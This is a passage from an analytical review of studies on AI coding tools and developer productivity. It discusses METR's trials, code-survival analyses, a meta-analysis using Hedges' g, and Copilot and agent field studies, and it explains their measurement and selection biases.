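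To find out why, they reanalysed one dataset in many different ways. It covers 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects. The pull requests date from before August 2025, and the researchers followed the code until the end of that year. They separated Devin, an agent that developers hand whole tasks to, from tools that developers supervise more closely, mainly GitHub Copilot. For each kind of agent, they compared code across all projects and then only within the same projects, using 22 combinations of measurement choices each time.

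The table gives the number of those 22 analyses in which agents' code lasted longer than human code, showed no significant difference, or was modified sooner. The two columns differ only in how the researchers calculated uncertainty.

| Agents and comparison | Every line independent (longer / no difference / sooner) | Lines grouped by project (longer / no difference / sooner) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, across projects | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
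| Supervised, within projects | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin, across projects | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin, within projects | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

The second method is better because a single commit that reorganises a project can modify thousands of lines, and counting each line as separate evidence makes a result look far more certain than it is. Treating one programming task as representative of all tasks is the same kind of error. For Devin, most of the "modified sooner" results disappear once the analysis accounts for lines changed in the same commit, and the three that remain are no more than chance would produce.

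The finding of no difference for Devin within projects is weak evidence, because only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code. With so few projects, the analysis could detect only a difference of about threefold or more in how quickly lines were modified. The evidence for Copilot, a supervised agent, is stronger. At any given time, developers were about 35% less likely to modify Copilot's lines than human lines in the same projects (interval 5% to 54%).

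Smaller choices, such as whether to count code copied in from other libraries, also affect the result. Some projects later replace such code all at once. In an earlier study of the same data, Rahman and colleagues found that including it raised the share of human lines modified from 30% to 50%, while the agents' share hardly changed. The largest human pull request alone added more than 34,000 lines, so the result can also depend on whether the analysis gives equal weight to each line or to each pull request.

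A modification also does not necessarily mean that something was wrong. Developers change code to extend it, and they may leave bad code alone because nobody wants to touch it. Studies often infer the reason for a change from keywords in the commit message, which can mislead. One message beginning with "fix" described a code style change, and in the earlier study the keyword "auth" matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. Three AI models that read the commits agreed with human judgements about as well as two people agreed with each other, and much better than the keywords did. After correction for the models' errors, about a quarter of modifications fixed a defect, whether agents or people had written the original code.

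These results make it unlikely that code from the supervised agents of mid-2025 needed drastically more repair than human code. But they cover only code that had survived review, and they count modifications rather than hours. One difficult repair could take longer than many routine edits, so the survival of lines can't determine *L*. Another study that Rahman and colleagues discuss found that the odds of needing a follow-up fix within 30 days were about 1.6 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones.

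### A lasting gap, or requirements nobody stated

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if a program can check the result, as tests do for code. The way models are trained could plausibly cause such a gap. METR points out that companies reward models for answers that pass automatic checks, which should make models improve faster at the work those checks cover than at other work. It is much harder to check automatically whether documentation is clear or whether other people can extend a design.

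On this reading, the short tasks in experiments would exaggerate AI's benefit more each year, because experimenters need tasks that they can score. METR's comparison with maintainers is evidence of a gap, but only weak evidence that the gap is growing. The gap between the grader's pass rate and the adjusted acceptance rate widened by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the figure fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and on scikit-learn alone the gap seemed to narrow. The newest model dates from September 2025, so the comparison doesn't cover the following year.

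Alternatively, agents may fail to meet many requirements only because nobody has told them what is required. The agent in METR's 2025 comparison had detailed instructions for testing and submitting its work, but they didn't mention documentation, and most of its patches lacked adequate documentation. A one-line rule was almost always enough to get Zhu and colleagues' agents to use a required format. Even when agents still fall short, adding a missing comment or fixing a badly formatted line may take only a minute.

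Some of METR's own evidence counts against this. METR told the agent to run the project's formatting and linting checks, yet 11 of the 15 patches had formatting, linting or type errors. All 15 patches had at least three of the five kinds of problem, and even small faults add up for a maintainer, who has to notice each one before asking for a correction. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested were about a year newer and had only one rule to follow, so their success shows that stating a requirement can work, but doesn't show that agents will follow a long list of them.

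Other requirements are hard to state. In one Hypothesis issue, a maintainer had advised handling a new kind of type "in much the same way" as an existing one. The agent's solution was short and sensible, but it failed two tests because it ignored any special rule that a user had registered for the new type. It is debatable whether the agent lacked information or judgement, since it had a pointer to the relevant code but no explicit requirement. Listing every such case in advance would require maintainers to do much of the work themselves.

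The two readings therefore probably apply to different parts of the work. Standards for formatting, documentation and test coverage are the easiest to write down or check automatically, and AI models that grade code quality could extend training to vaguer ones. It is harder to write a rule for choosing a design that will suit future changes, and the effects of a bad choice may take years to appear.

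METR suggests comparing the time agents and people take to produce a finished patch. One way would be to return each rejected patch to the agent with the maintainer's comments and record how many minutes the maintainer spends before accepting it. If the missing requirements are easy to meet, one short round of comments should usually be enough. If they depend on judgement, maintainers should need several rounds, or give up and write the change themselves. The agent's time would matter less than the maintainer's, because the maintainer can do something else while the agent revises a patch, but someone has to read each new version.

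## Length limits and missing tasks

Experiments on real work still cover only part of it. Researchers need tasks that people can finish during the study, and when developers supply their own tasks, they choose which ones to submit. Either kind of selection can change the estimate of AI's effect, even if every task is real and randomization works perfectly.

### What a two-hour limit leaves out

The web server task took participants between one and three hours on average. Google's team shortened its task to fit in one session, and METR asked developers in its early-2025 trial to split up issues that would take longer than two hours. One of those developers told Becker and colleagues that the issues were the usual tasks, "but sampled from the small end."

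Short issues tend to be better defined than long ones. Becker and colleagues expect AI to do better when the requirements are clear, but expert developers may do better too, which leaves AI less time to save. So they can't say which way the length limit biased their result.

In the simple model used earlier to explain the slowdown, the change in completion time is *c*/*w* − *p*, so the bias could go in either direction. On a longer task, the attempt may take less time relative to the work it could replace, but the AI may also be less likely to succeed. The numbers in the table are invented.

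| Task | By hand (*w*) | AI attempt (*c*) | Chance of success (*p*) | Change in completion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short issue | 2 hours | 30 min | 40% | −15% |
| Long project, if agents cope well | 20 hours | 2 hours | 40% | −30% |
| Long project, if agents usually fail | 20 hours | 2 hours | 5% | +5% |

A trial limited to short issues would find a 15% reduction in time under either of the last two rows. The real contrast is probably smaller than the model's, because developers can often keep part of a failed attempt at a long project.

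Splitting a long project into short issues doesn't fully solve the problem. The developer has to plan the project before splitting it, and the trial doesn't time that planning, so any help or hindrance from AI at that stage goes unrecorded. The pieces may also end up in different conditions, in which case code that AI wrote for one piece could make the next piece easier or harder for a developer working without AI.

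The METR trial also left out other parts of the developers' work, such as design discussions and reviewing other people's changes. If AI made little difference to those, the 19% slowdown on issues would overstate the slowdown across the whole job. Likewise, a trial that left out the same work and found a speedup would overstate the speedup.

Length limits matter more as agents improve. In a note on how AI changes which tasks people choose, METR (2026) says agents can complete some software projects that would take a person days or weeks. The evidence it cites comes from reproducing existing programs, which may suit agents unusually well. But a trial of two-hour issues can't show whether agents save developers time on these longer projects.

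### METR's second experiment

In August 2025 METR began another experiment in which developers worked on their own tasks, this time with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. The data cover 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience, and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. Many open-source developers took up coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex during 2025.

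| Developers | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the first trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both late-2025 intervals include no change, but the returning developers' result still looks very different from the first trial's. The intervals for these two results overlap slightly, but if they are independent 95% intervals, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time.

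That calculation assumes the ten who returned were typical of the original sixteen. If the six who stayed away were those AI had slowed down most, the group's result would have improved even with the same tools. Comparing the same ten people in both periods would remove this problem, though their tasks and pay would still differ. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

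The new recruits' estimated gain was smaller than the returning developers', which is also surprising because of the projects they worked on. METR recruited them from a wider range of projects, including smaller, less mature and more greenfield ones. After the first trial, Becker and colleagues had suggested that AI might substantially speed up work on small greenfield projects.

The comparison is too imprecise to refute the suggestion. The ratio of completion time with AI to completion time without it was 15% lower for the returning developers than for the recruits (0.82 versus 0.96). But the interval around that difference runs from about 37% lower to 16% higher, so the recruits may have gained more. The recruits also worked on their own existing projects, so most of them presumably knew the code well. METR gives a single estimate for all 47 recruits, which could combine a large time saving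 on greenfield projects with none on mature ones.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

A larger sample would narrow these intervals, but it would still lack the people and tasks that never entered the experiment. METR found it harder than before to recruit and keep developers, because more of them didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of the developers it surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. The share of tasks they withheld could be much smaller.

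One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. If that estimate was right, AI would cut the time on these missing tasks by 90%. A two-hour limit would include them only if it referred to time with AI, so the wording of a length limit can determine whether the tasks with the largest savings count.

Developers left other tasks unfinished after random assignment. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. In the first trial, by contrast, Becker and colleagues found that dropped tasks were unlikely to explain the slowdown.

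An experiment can miss AI's effect if developers withhold tasks or abandon them. Suppose a developer has four equally common kinds of task. Three take an hour with or without AI, while the fourth takes five hours without it and one hour with it. AI therefore cuts the average time from two hours to one. If the developer withholds the fourth kind, both averages are one hour and the experiment finds no effect. That result is correct for the tasks it covers, but not for the developer's work as a whole. If the developer submits all four kinds but abandons the fourth whenever AI is forbidden, both averages are again one hour. The result is then wrong even for the tasks in the experiment, because the completed tasks in the two groups are no longer the same mix.

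METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept a task they might have to do without AI. METR thinks refusals rose mainly because developers expected more from AI, but that lower pay probably contributed. Because pay and tools changed at the same time, the increase in refusals is an unreliable measure of how much more useful AI had become.

Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy, which made it hard for them to say how long the original task had taken. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, waits 40 minutes, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. The developer spends 50% less time working on the task, but it takes 50% longer from start to finish. The first figure is better for estimating how much work a developer can get through, and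 the second for predicting when a particular task will be ready. A developer who reports from memory may give a figure between the two.

Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work, or the number of tests and documents they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. In those cases, the times with and without AI are for slightly different jobs.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds on the time AI saved these developers, but adds that selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. A lower bound is plausible but not certain, because it depends on developers withholding the tasks on which AI would save the most time. The first trial gives this assumption some support, since developers were too optimistic overall but had some sense of where AI would help. However, if developers forgot some of the time they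 spent supervising agents, the estimated saving would be too high.

### A second look at METR's data

If AI would have greatly sped up the tasks developers withheld, the tasks they did submit should show some sign of that benefit. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for such signs in METR's published data and estimated that AI cut completion time by 6% across the whole sample. Combining METR's estimates for its two groups gives the same figure, with an interval from roughly 16% less time to 5% more.

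TFD then separated the tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. These took about 12% less time with AI, and the rest took 5% less. This fits METR's explanation, because withholding tasks with larger savings would lower the average saving.

This support is weak, however. TFD reports no uncertainty for either figure, and its one-hour cut-off was chosen after experimenting, with the aim of getting a larger speedup. AI also can't save an hour on a task unless the task would take more than an hour without it, so the comparison partly separates long tasks from short ones. The larger saving might come mostly from task length rather than from developers' ability to predict where AI would help.

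The time saved also seemed to vary between developers, and the highest estimate for any one person was 25%. TFD used this in a rough adjustment, which assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing and that the missing developers saved at least 25%. This gave an estimated saving of about 20%. TFD says that the adjustment can't truly correct for selection and that the result isn't a best guess.

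Half is probably too high an estimate for the share of tasks that were missing, since METR's survey counted developers who withheld any tasks. But AI could also save much more time on the missing tasks than on any in the data. If tasks with a 90% saving made up a fifth of the hours that developers would need without AI, and AI saved 6% on the rest, the total saving would be about 23%. The submitted tasks can't show whether developers have that much high-saving work.

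### When AI changes which tasks people do

Even a complete list of a developer's tasks may not show how much more they achieve with AI, because AI affects what goes on the list. In an example from METR's note on the choice of tasks, an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four making code changes, and each document or code change takes an hour. When AI halves the time for a code change, the engineer still spends four hours on each activity, but now produces eight code changes a day instead of four, and the same four documents.

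The percentage of time saved depends on which day's work we time. The old list of four documents and four changes would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a saving of 25%. The new list takes eight hours with AI instead of twelve, a saving of 33%. METR shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of the engineer's work lies between these two figures. The 25% figure leaves out the benefit of switching to tasks that AI has sped up, while the 33% figure includes tasks that weren't worth doing when they took longer.

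The gap between the savings on the two lists widens as AI gets faster. If a code change takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the saving is 40% on the old list and 67% on the new one, so tasks chosen with AI in mind would considerably exaggerate the benefit. Whether the new list shows the larger saving depends on whether people judge correctly where AI saves time.

Tasks in an own-task experiment probably fall somewhere between the two lists, because developers choose them knowing that they may or may not have AI. METR (2026) makes this point about both its trials in a report on a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (67% less time), but on questions about the value of their work, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR had expected speed to increase more than value, since people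 can use AI to build things like an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a long time but matters little to the project.

A survey can include people who would refuse to work without AI, but it has its own selection bias. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and respondents who used AI more reported larger gains. Respondents may also have misjudged their gains. METR staff, who knew how badly developers had overestimated AI's benefit in the first trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents put their gain in value at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

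The trial misses tasks that people won't do without AI. Records of AI use have a similar bias, since they include only tasks that people chose to give to AI. For example, METR's *Notes* list a February 2026 analysis that used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to estimate an upper bound on the productivity gain.

METR has also tried to measure progress without timing individual tasks. Between August and October 2026, it examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D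 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This kind of assessment can capture the effects of long projects and of work that nobody would attempt without AI, but it doesn't measure how completion time changes for any particular kind of work.

### Why METR considered fixed tasks again

In its February update, METR listed six ways to continue measuring AI's effect, including a return to fixed-task experiments. In these experiments, researchers choose the tasks, so participants can't withhold any. Everyone also works to the same completion criterion, and a session of a few hours is easier to observe than weeks of ordinary work.

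Another option was to assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. This would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but developers who rely on AI would be even less willing to join if they might lose it completely. The experiment would also need more people, because researchers couldn't compare the same developer's work with and without AI.

Returning to fixed tasks would remove much of what made METR's trials realistic. Participants would no longer work in code they had known for years, for reviewers whose standards they had learned. If a study used only one task, researchers would again be unable to estimate how AI's benefit varies between tasks. The tasks would also still be a selected sample, because researchers tend to choose work that is short and easy to score.

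People would also still be reluctant to work without AI, although more of them might accept it for an afternoon than for half their work. Someone used to working with an agent may give up on a long task without one, or secretly use one. METR expects trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of doing tasks without AI grows.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run experiments on how AI affects people's performance, many of them in biology. One expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group probably can't get the drug. Short, tightly controlled studies reduce that risk but look less like ordinary AI use. Researchers also have to decide what the control group may use. Some allow only basic web search, while others provide other software or human experts, so the measured benefit means something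 different in each case.

Some of the researchers proposed that organisations build shared libraries of standard tasks. This would spread the cost of developing tasks, and experts could judge how realistic each one was before anyone knew the results. A large enough library would also let researchers measure variation between tasks, though only among the kinds of work it included.

A forum post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests replacing the control group with estimates of how long tasks would take without AI. For example, it estimates that a basic JavaScript interpreter might take a person 80 hours. Engineers would build it with the latest agent, and the researchers would compare their time with the estimate. The post puts the cost of testing each new model on 50 tasks at about $10,000, assuming an hour per task with AI. Nobody would have to work without AI, and long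 tasks would become affordable. But errors in the estimates would distort the measured speedup. If the interpreter took 10 hours with AI and would really have taken 40 without it, the measured speedup would be eightfold when the true figure was fourfold. In METR's first trial, developers' forecasts for issues they did without AI had a correlation of only 0.59 with the actual times, even though they knew the code.

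METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot of another solution. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing AI model further. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

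Everyone in the pilot could use AI, which removed the main reason for refusing to take part. Participants had a set period to improve a measurable result, so even those who worked slowly produced a score. The pilot counted only the time participants were actively working, not the hours an agent worked alone.

The task is closer to research engineering than a web server is, but it is still a single task with an automatic measure of success. Time savings on this kind of work can also look large even when the final results are similar, because if most of the improvement comes early and the rest comes slowly, a small lead in performance can equal several hours of work. The 1.8 figure compares a newer model with an older one. To estimate how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI, METR would need someone to attempt the task without AI, or a reliable estimate of how long that would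 take.

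## Laboratory and field results compared

A single experiment covers a narrow range of work, but pooling many might show whether AI's benefit shrinks as the work becomes more realistic. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gathered studies published by 5 December 2025 that compared programming with and without AI. Fourteen of them measured productivity, and two of those supplied two results each, which gave 16 results to combine.

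Maier and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' *g*, a scale on which zero means no effect and a positive number means AI helped. The average was 0.33 (95% confidence interval: 0.09 to 0.58). It was 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Setting accounted for about 36% of the variation between studies, and they infer that the gains seen in experiments "diminish substantially in more realistic contexts".

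That may well be true, but the three averages make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. The scale itself widens the gap between laboratory and field results, and the two groups of studies differ in much more than realism. Results also vary widely around the overall average. Based on the published estimate of that variation, a new study of the same general kind could plausibly find a *g* anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.3.

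### What Hedges' g measures

Hedges' *g* expresses a difference between two averages as a multiple of how much individual results vary:

*g* = *J* × (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ *SD*

*SD* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual times or counts spread around their average. *J* corrects a slight upward bias in small samples and is 0.99 for a study of 70 people. For completion times the sign is reversed, so that faster work gives a positive *g*. Ignoring *J*, the size of *g* is the percentage change times the average without AI, divided by the standard deviation. The same percentage change therefore gives a smaller *g* when individual results vary more.

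Two rows in the table come from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), which studied developers at Microsoft and two other companies. The values of *g* are approximations based on published averages and standard deviations.

| Result | Change with AI | Average without AI | Standard deviation | Approximate *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server trial, minutes | 55.8% less | 161 | 115 | 0.77 |
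| Google trial, minutes | 16% less | 114 | 60 | 0.30 |
| Microsoft, pull requests per week | 27% more | 0.86 | 1.49 | 0.16 |
| Microsoft, commits per week | 18% more | 9.43 | 14.86 | 0.12 |

The 16% time saving at Google is equivalent to a 19% rise in output per hour. Pull requests at Microsoft rose by more, but the *g* there is only about half of Google's because weekly counts vary enormously, partly because developers completed no pull requests in 63% of the weeks recorded. If Copilot had doubled the number of commits at Microsoft, *g* would have been about 0.63, still below the laboratory average of 0.73. Counting by the quarter instead of the week would smooth out the quiet periods and raise *g* without any change in how much the tool helped.

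One of the conversions lowers some field results further. For some studies that followed projects or people over time, Maier and colleagues had to divide the estimated effect by the standard deviation across all units and periods. That standard deviation includes permanent differences between large and small projects, which the original analysis had already removed from the effect. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting *g* is conservative. None of the laboratory results needed this conversion.

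### What else changes with the setting

The table groups the 16 results by setting, using the details that Maier and colleagues published for each study.

| Feature | Laboratory (7 results) | Companies (4 results) | Open source (5 results) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average *g* | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Outcome | Time (7) | Time (1), commits (2), lines of code (1) | Time (1), commits (4) |
| Participants | Students or mixed groups | Experienced | Experienced |
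| Tool | Copilot (3), others (4) | Copilot (2), others (2) | Copilot (3), Cursor (2) |
| Use of AI | Available for assigned tasks | Offered for one task (1) or ordinary work (3) | Allowed on chosen tasks (1) or inferred for whole projects (4) |
| Assessed as randomized trials | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Higher risk of bias | 7 | 2 | 1 |

All seven laboratory results measure completion time, but only two of the nine field results do. Those two, from the Google and METR trials, were both below the laboratory average, as expected if realism reduces the benefit. But Google's engineers worked on a synthetic task, so METR's trial is the only one of the 16 results that timed people on real work. The meta-analysis therefore adds little to what that trial already showed about completion times.

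A study's setting is also a poor guide to the kind of task it used. The Google trial counts as a company study because of where it took place, while the study in which students extended a 3,818-line application counts as a laboratory study even though they worked in existing code. Maier and colleagues planned to compare types of coding task directly, but dropped this because they couldn't sort the studies into meaningful categories.

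The data also can't separate the effect of setting from that of experience. The researchers classed anyone who worked in a company or contributed to open source as experienced, and described the remaining samples as students or mixed groups, so participant level and setting overlap almost completely. They tested each feature separately, and only setting was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that setting is the cause. With 16 results and so much overlap, a joint analysis could hardly have separated the features' effects.

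Some of the apparent effect of realism could come from weaker methods in the laboratory. All seven laboratory results carried a high risk of bias, often because participants worked under both conditions and the analysis didn't allow for practice or fatigue. Across all settings, results with a higher risk of bias averaged 0.50, compared with 0.08 for the others, a difference that chance could produce about 9% of the time. A test for publication bias found the lopsided pattern that missing null results can cause, although a standard correction added no missing studies.

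The averages within each setting are also imprecise. The company average has a p-value of 0.448, which implies an interval from about −0.30 to 0.68. Two laboratory studies, one by Weber and colleagues and one of beginners learning to program, disproportionately influenced the overall average. Leaving out the more influential one lowers that average from 0.33 to 0.24. The 14 studies do not include the small laboratory trial by Vaithilingam and colleagues, which found no clear time saving.

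### How far the choice of outcome can move a result

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* reviews 45 papers on AI coding assistants and counts 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts, with a typical paper using about five. Even task completion time was measured differently across studies. Some researchers timed developers, while others asked them how far they agreed with a statement about speed, sometimes for a whole task and sometimes for part of one. Because the measures vary so much, the review concludes that results are usually comparable only in direction and treats a statistical meta-analysis as infeasible for now.

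Maier and colleagues avoided part of this problem by excluding self-reported productivity. This was sensible, since the review found that 71% of results based on perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of objective ones. But pooling results measured in minutes with results measured in commits is still valid only if both reflect the same benefit.

Researchers also rarely record the factors that could explain the differences. Of the 27 papers in the review that explicitly studied productivity, only 15 discussed any factor that might have influenced their results. Together they named 44 factors, 21 of which appeared only in METR's paper on its first trial. If most papers don't report a codebase's size or a developer's familiarity with it, someone combining the studies later can't adjust for them.

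The estimated effect of AI can depend on which outcome is measured, even when the people and the tool stay the same. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public GitHub activity with records of AI tool use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The table gives the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The autocomplete users adopted Copilot in 2022, and the agent users adopted tools such as Claude Code in 2025.

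| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human work, such as reviewing code and preparing releases, that AI speeds up less than writing code. More verbose code would also inflate the line counts at the top of the table. Either way, a researcher who counted lines in one setting and releases in another could find a large gap even if the tool helped equally in both.

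### Three companies that offered Copilot

Cui and colleagues provide the best randomized evidence from ordinary company work. Microsoft began its experiment in September 2022 with 1,746 developers and invited about half of them to use Copilot. Accenture followed in July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia and also gave those it invited a training session. An anonymous third company invited all 3,054 of its developers in random order within a few weeks.

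Not all developers who were invited to use Copilot did so. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails in February 2023 raised the figure above 40%. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on developers who took up Copilot because of the invitation. In its simplest form, the method divides the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in how many used the tool. For example, if invitations raised average output by 8% and the share of users by 32 percentage points, the estimated effect on those users would be 25%.

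| Company | Change in pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | +18% | 19 points |
| Anonymous company | +54% | 43 points |
| Combined | +26% | 10 points |

The combined estimate for pull requests has a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. Each company is weighted by the precision of its estimate, and Microsoft has almost two-thirds of the weight. Commits rose by 14%, which could easily be due to chance, and builds (runs that turn source code into a working program) rose by 38%. Accenture abandoned another experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including it would lower the estimate for pull requests to 21%.

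The meta-analysis used this study's result for commits, in line with its general preference for that measure, and this was the weaker of the two results. Commits and pull requests are both defensible measures, but the familiar 26% is the result for pull requests.

Cui and colleagues say it is perhaps unsurprising that their estimate is much smaller than the web server trial's, since some real tasks suit Copilot less well and coding is only part of the job. They add that developers may spend only some of the time they save on more coding, in which case the two experiments would produce different estimates even if Copilot saved the same share of time in both.

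Suppose a developer completes four pull requests a week and spends three hours coding each. An assistant that cuts coding time by a third frees four hours a week. If the developer spends all four hours on more pull requests, the total rises to six, an increase of 50%. If half of the time goes into meetings and the rest into pull requests, the total rises to five, an increase of 25%. If all of it goes into other work, the total stays at four. An experiment that timed the coding would find a 33% saving in every case.

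The count can also rise without anyone working faster, for instance if developers choose easier tasks. But a months-long experiment can capture benefits that a timed session misses, such as growing skill with the tool. Its estimate also depends on how much people use the tool. Cui and colleagues counted developers as users from the first time they tried Copilot, even if they later stopped. This is the right comparison for a company that wants to know the effect of introducing the tool, but it understates the effect of steady use.

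The 26% from offering a tool for ordinary work is therefore better evidence of how many pull requests a company can expect, while timing the tool's use on one task is better evidence of how long a particular piece of work will take. A smaller percentage in the field doesn't by itself show that AI helps less with each real task.

### Whether better models have raised the gains

Maier and colleagues also calculated a running average by adding the studies one at a time in order of publication. The average stayed modest and settled at 0.33, so they suggest that more capable models may not be a main driver of productivity gains.

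A running average is slow to show change because every early study still counts towards the latest figure. Publication dates can also mislead. The experiments at the three companies were published in 2024, for example, but Microsoft's began in 2022. Most of the 14 studies tested autocomplete or chat tools, so the series contains little evidence about coding agents and none about the models of 2026.

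The mix of settings changed as well. The three studies from 2022 and 2023 all took place in laboratories, whereas three of the four from 2025 concerned open-source projects. A shift like this can hide an improvement. In the invented numbers below, AI's benefit doubles in both settings, but the average hardly changes.

| Period | Laboratory studies | Field studies | Average *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
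| Early | 3, each with *g* = 0.40 | 1 with *g* = 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Late | 1 with *g* = 0.80 | 3, each with *g* = 0.20 | 0.35 |

Demirer and colleagues used the same method and outcomes for successive tools, so their comparison over time is more informative. The effect on commits was about three times as large for agents as for autocomplete. They also followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The effect on this fixed group fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early users of Copilot in 2022 showed no such rise, and Copilot's underlying model didn't change during the period studied.

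These figures probably overstate the gain in total output. They average each person's percentage change, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. With agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would inflate the estimates. By the same method, commits rose by 23% in the long run among developers who began using Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. That is far below the 109% for agents, so busy periods are unlikely to explain the whole effect. The evidence suggests that gains grew as the tools improved, but it can't show how much time the tools saved on a given task.

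### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

In early 2026 Microsoft gave its engineers access to two command-line coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied the effect on merged pull requests. They compared engineers who never used either agent with engineers who used at least one in the week of 5 January and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout.

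Nobody assigned the agents at random, so the researchers estimated how much the adopters would have produced without them. They fitted a statistical model to 15 months of data from before the rollout, relating the adopters' daily output to that of the other engineers. They then used the other engineers' output after the rollout to predict the adopters' output, and compared the prediction with the actual output up to 29 April.

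Adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop that could be due to chance. But in the open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the initial surge was gone after two months. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that newer tools may explain the difference. The Cursor study also tracked whole projects, where enthusiastic early users may have made up a shrinking share of contributors.

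This 24% and the 26% from the earlier experiments are measured against different baselines. The earlier experiments compared Copilot with no AI assistant, whereas Microsoft's engineers in 2026 had already had Copilot in their editors for years, so the 24% is a gain on top of whatever Copilot already provided. The similar figures therefore don't mean that nothing had improved. If both figures applied to the same developers, they would combine to about 56% more pull requests than with no AI, though the two studies are too different for that to be a real estimate.

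The main threat, as in the Cursor study, is that engineers may have adopted the agents just as a busy period began. The researchers tested their method by pretending the rollout happened in October 2025, and found a change of −1.1% (interval −10.6% to 8.6%). This result makes a steady difference in trend between the groups unlikely, but it can't rule out a burst of work that began in January.

A second analysis compared each engineer's weeks with and without the agents, which removes permanent differences between people. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used one on five or more days. But engineers may have used the agents more in some weeks because they had more code to write. Murphy-Hill and colleagues call the result an association because the tasks in heavy-use weeks may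 also have been lighter.

The difference between the two agents is one reason for that caution. Engineers produced 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks without an agent, and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code, although developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code for this kind of work. Engineers may have used the two for different tasks, or Copilot CLI may have worked better with Microsoft's systems. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, and they disclose that this may have influenced the study.

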